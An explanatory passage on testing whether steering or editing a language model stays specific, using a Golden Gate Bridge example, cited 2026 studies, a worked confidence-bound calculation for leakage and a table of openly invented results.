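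If a model should mention the Golden Gate Bridge only to visitors to San Francisco, a general check would use exams and fluency scores. A control check would use questions about other bridges and other cities to see whether the answers have changed. A robustness check would repeat those questions in other languages, in unusual wording and late in long conversations.

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, of which eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity. In their own experiments, steering that left related behavior mostly intact on familiar inputs often disrupted it on unfamiliar ones.

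A good exam score is weak evidence about the other two. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a technique that adds a vector during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn an unwanted trait. Exam scores and coherence hardly changed. But when the vector targeted hallucination, the success rate of harmful requests fell by 39 to 85 percentage points on three models, a much larger change than the change in hallucination. This side effect sounds welcome, but it was unintended, and the exam scores didn't reflect it.

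Averages can also hide failures. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested whether steering keeps its effect under various changes to the prompt. Many setups did reasonably well on average but failed badly under one particular change. A report on an edit should therefore give the worst result alongside the mean.

### A leakage test with numbers

Suppose a company puts 400 unrelated questions to its edited model and finds no mention of the bridge. That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If each answer has a probability $p$ of mentioning the bridge, the chance of seeing no mentions in 400 independent answers is $(1-p)^{400}$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

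$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{400} = 0.75\%$$

A model that passed this test could therefore still mention the bridge in up to 0.75% of unrelated answers. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 answers without a mention, and for 0.01% it would need 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample of what users ask. Asking forty questions ten times each wouldn't meet this assumption, because the repeats mostly provide information about the same forty questions. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every leak. A word search would miss an answer that recommends reddish orange paint for its visibility in fog. If the company misses one leak in five, the limit rises from 0.75% to about 0.94%.

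Unrelated questions are only one part of the test. The company also needs questions where the bridge belongs, near misses, and long conversations, and it should put all of them to the unedited model as well. Here are some invented results, with 400 questions of each kind:

| Kind of question | Example | Mentions, no edit | Mentions, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | How do I remove a coffee stain? | 0 | 0 |
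| Related | What should I see in San Francisco? | 240 | 380 |
| Near miss | How do suspension cables carry weight? | 8 | 48 |

The edit works on related questions and looks perfect on unrelated ones, but on near misses, mentions rose from 2% to 12%. If the two runs are treated as independent, that is an increase of 10 percentage points, give or take about 3.5, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The company needed the unedited run to tell how many of the 48 mentions the edit had caused, since the model sometimes brings up the bridge on its own. It also needed the related questions, because an edit that did nothing would otherwise pass.

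For long conversations, the company should count how many conversations contain a stray mention rather than how many replies do. At a rate of 0.75% per reply, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 31% chance of at least one stray mention if the replies were independent. They aren't, because the first mention becomes part of the input for every later reply. Twenty conversations of 20 replies each also make 400 replies, but even if none of them mentions the bridge, the true share of conversations with a stray mention could still be as high as 14%.
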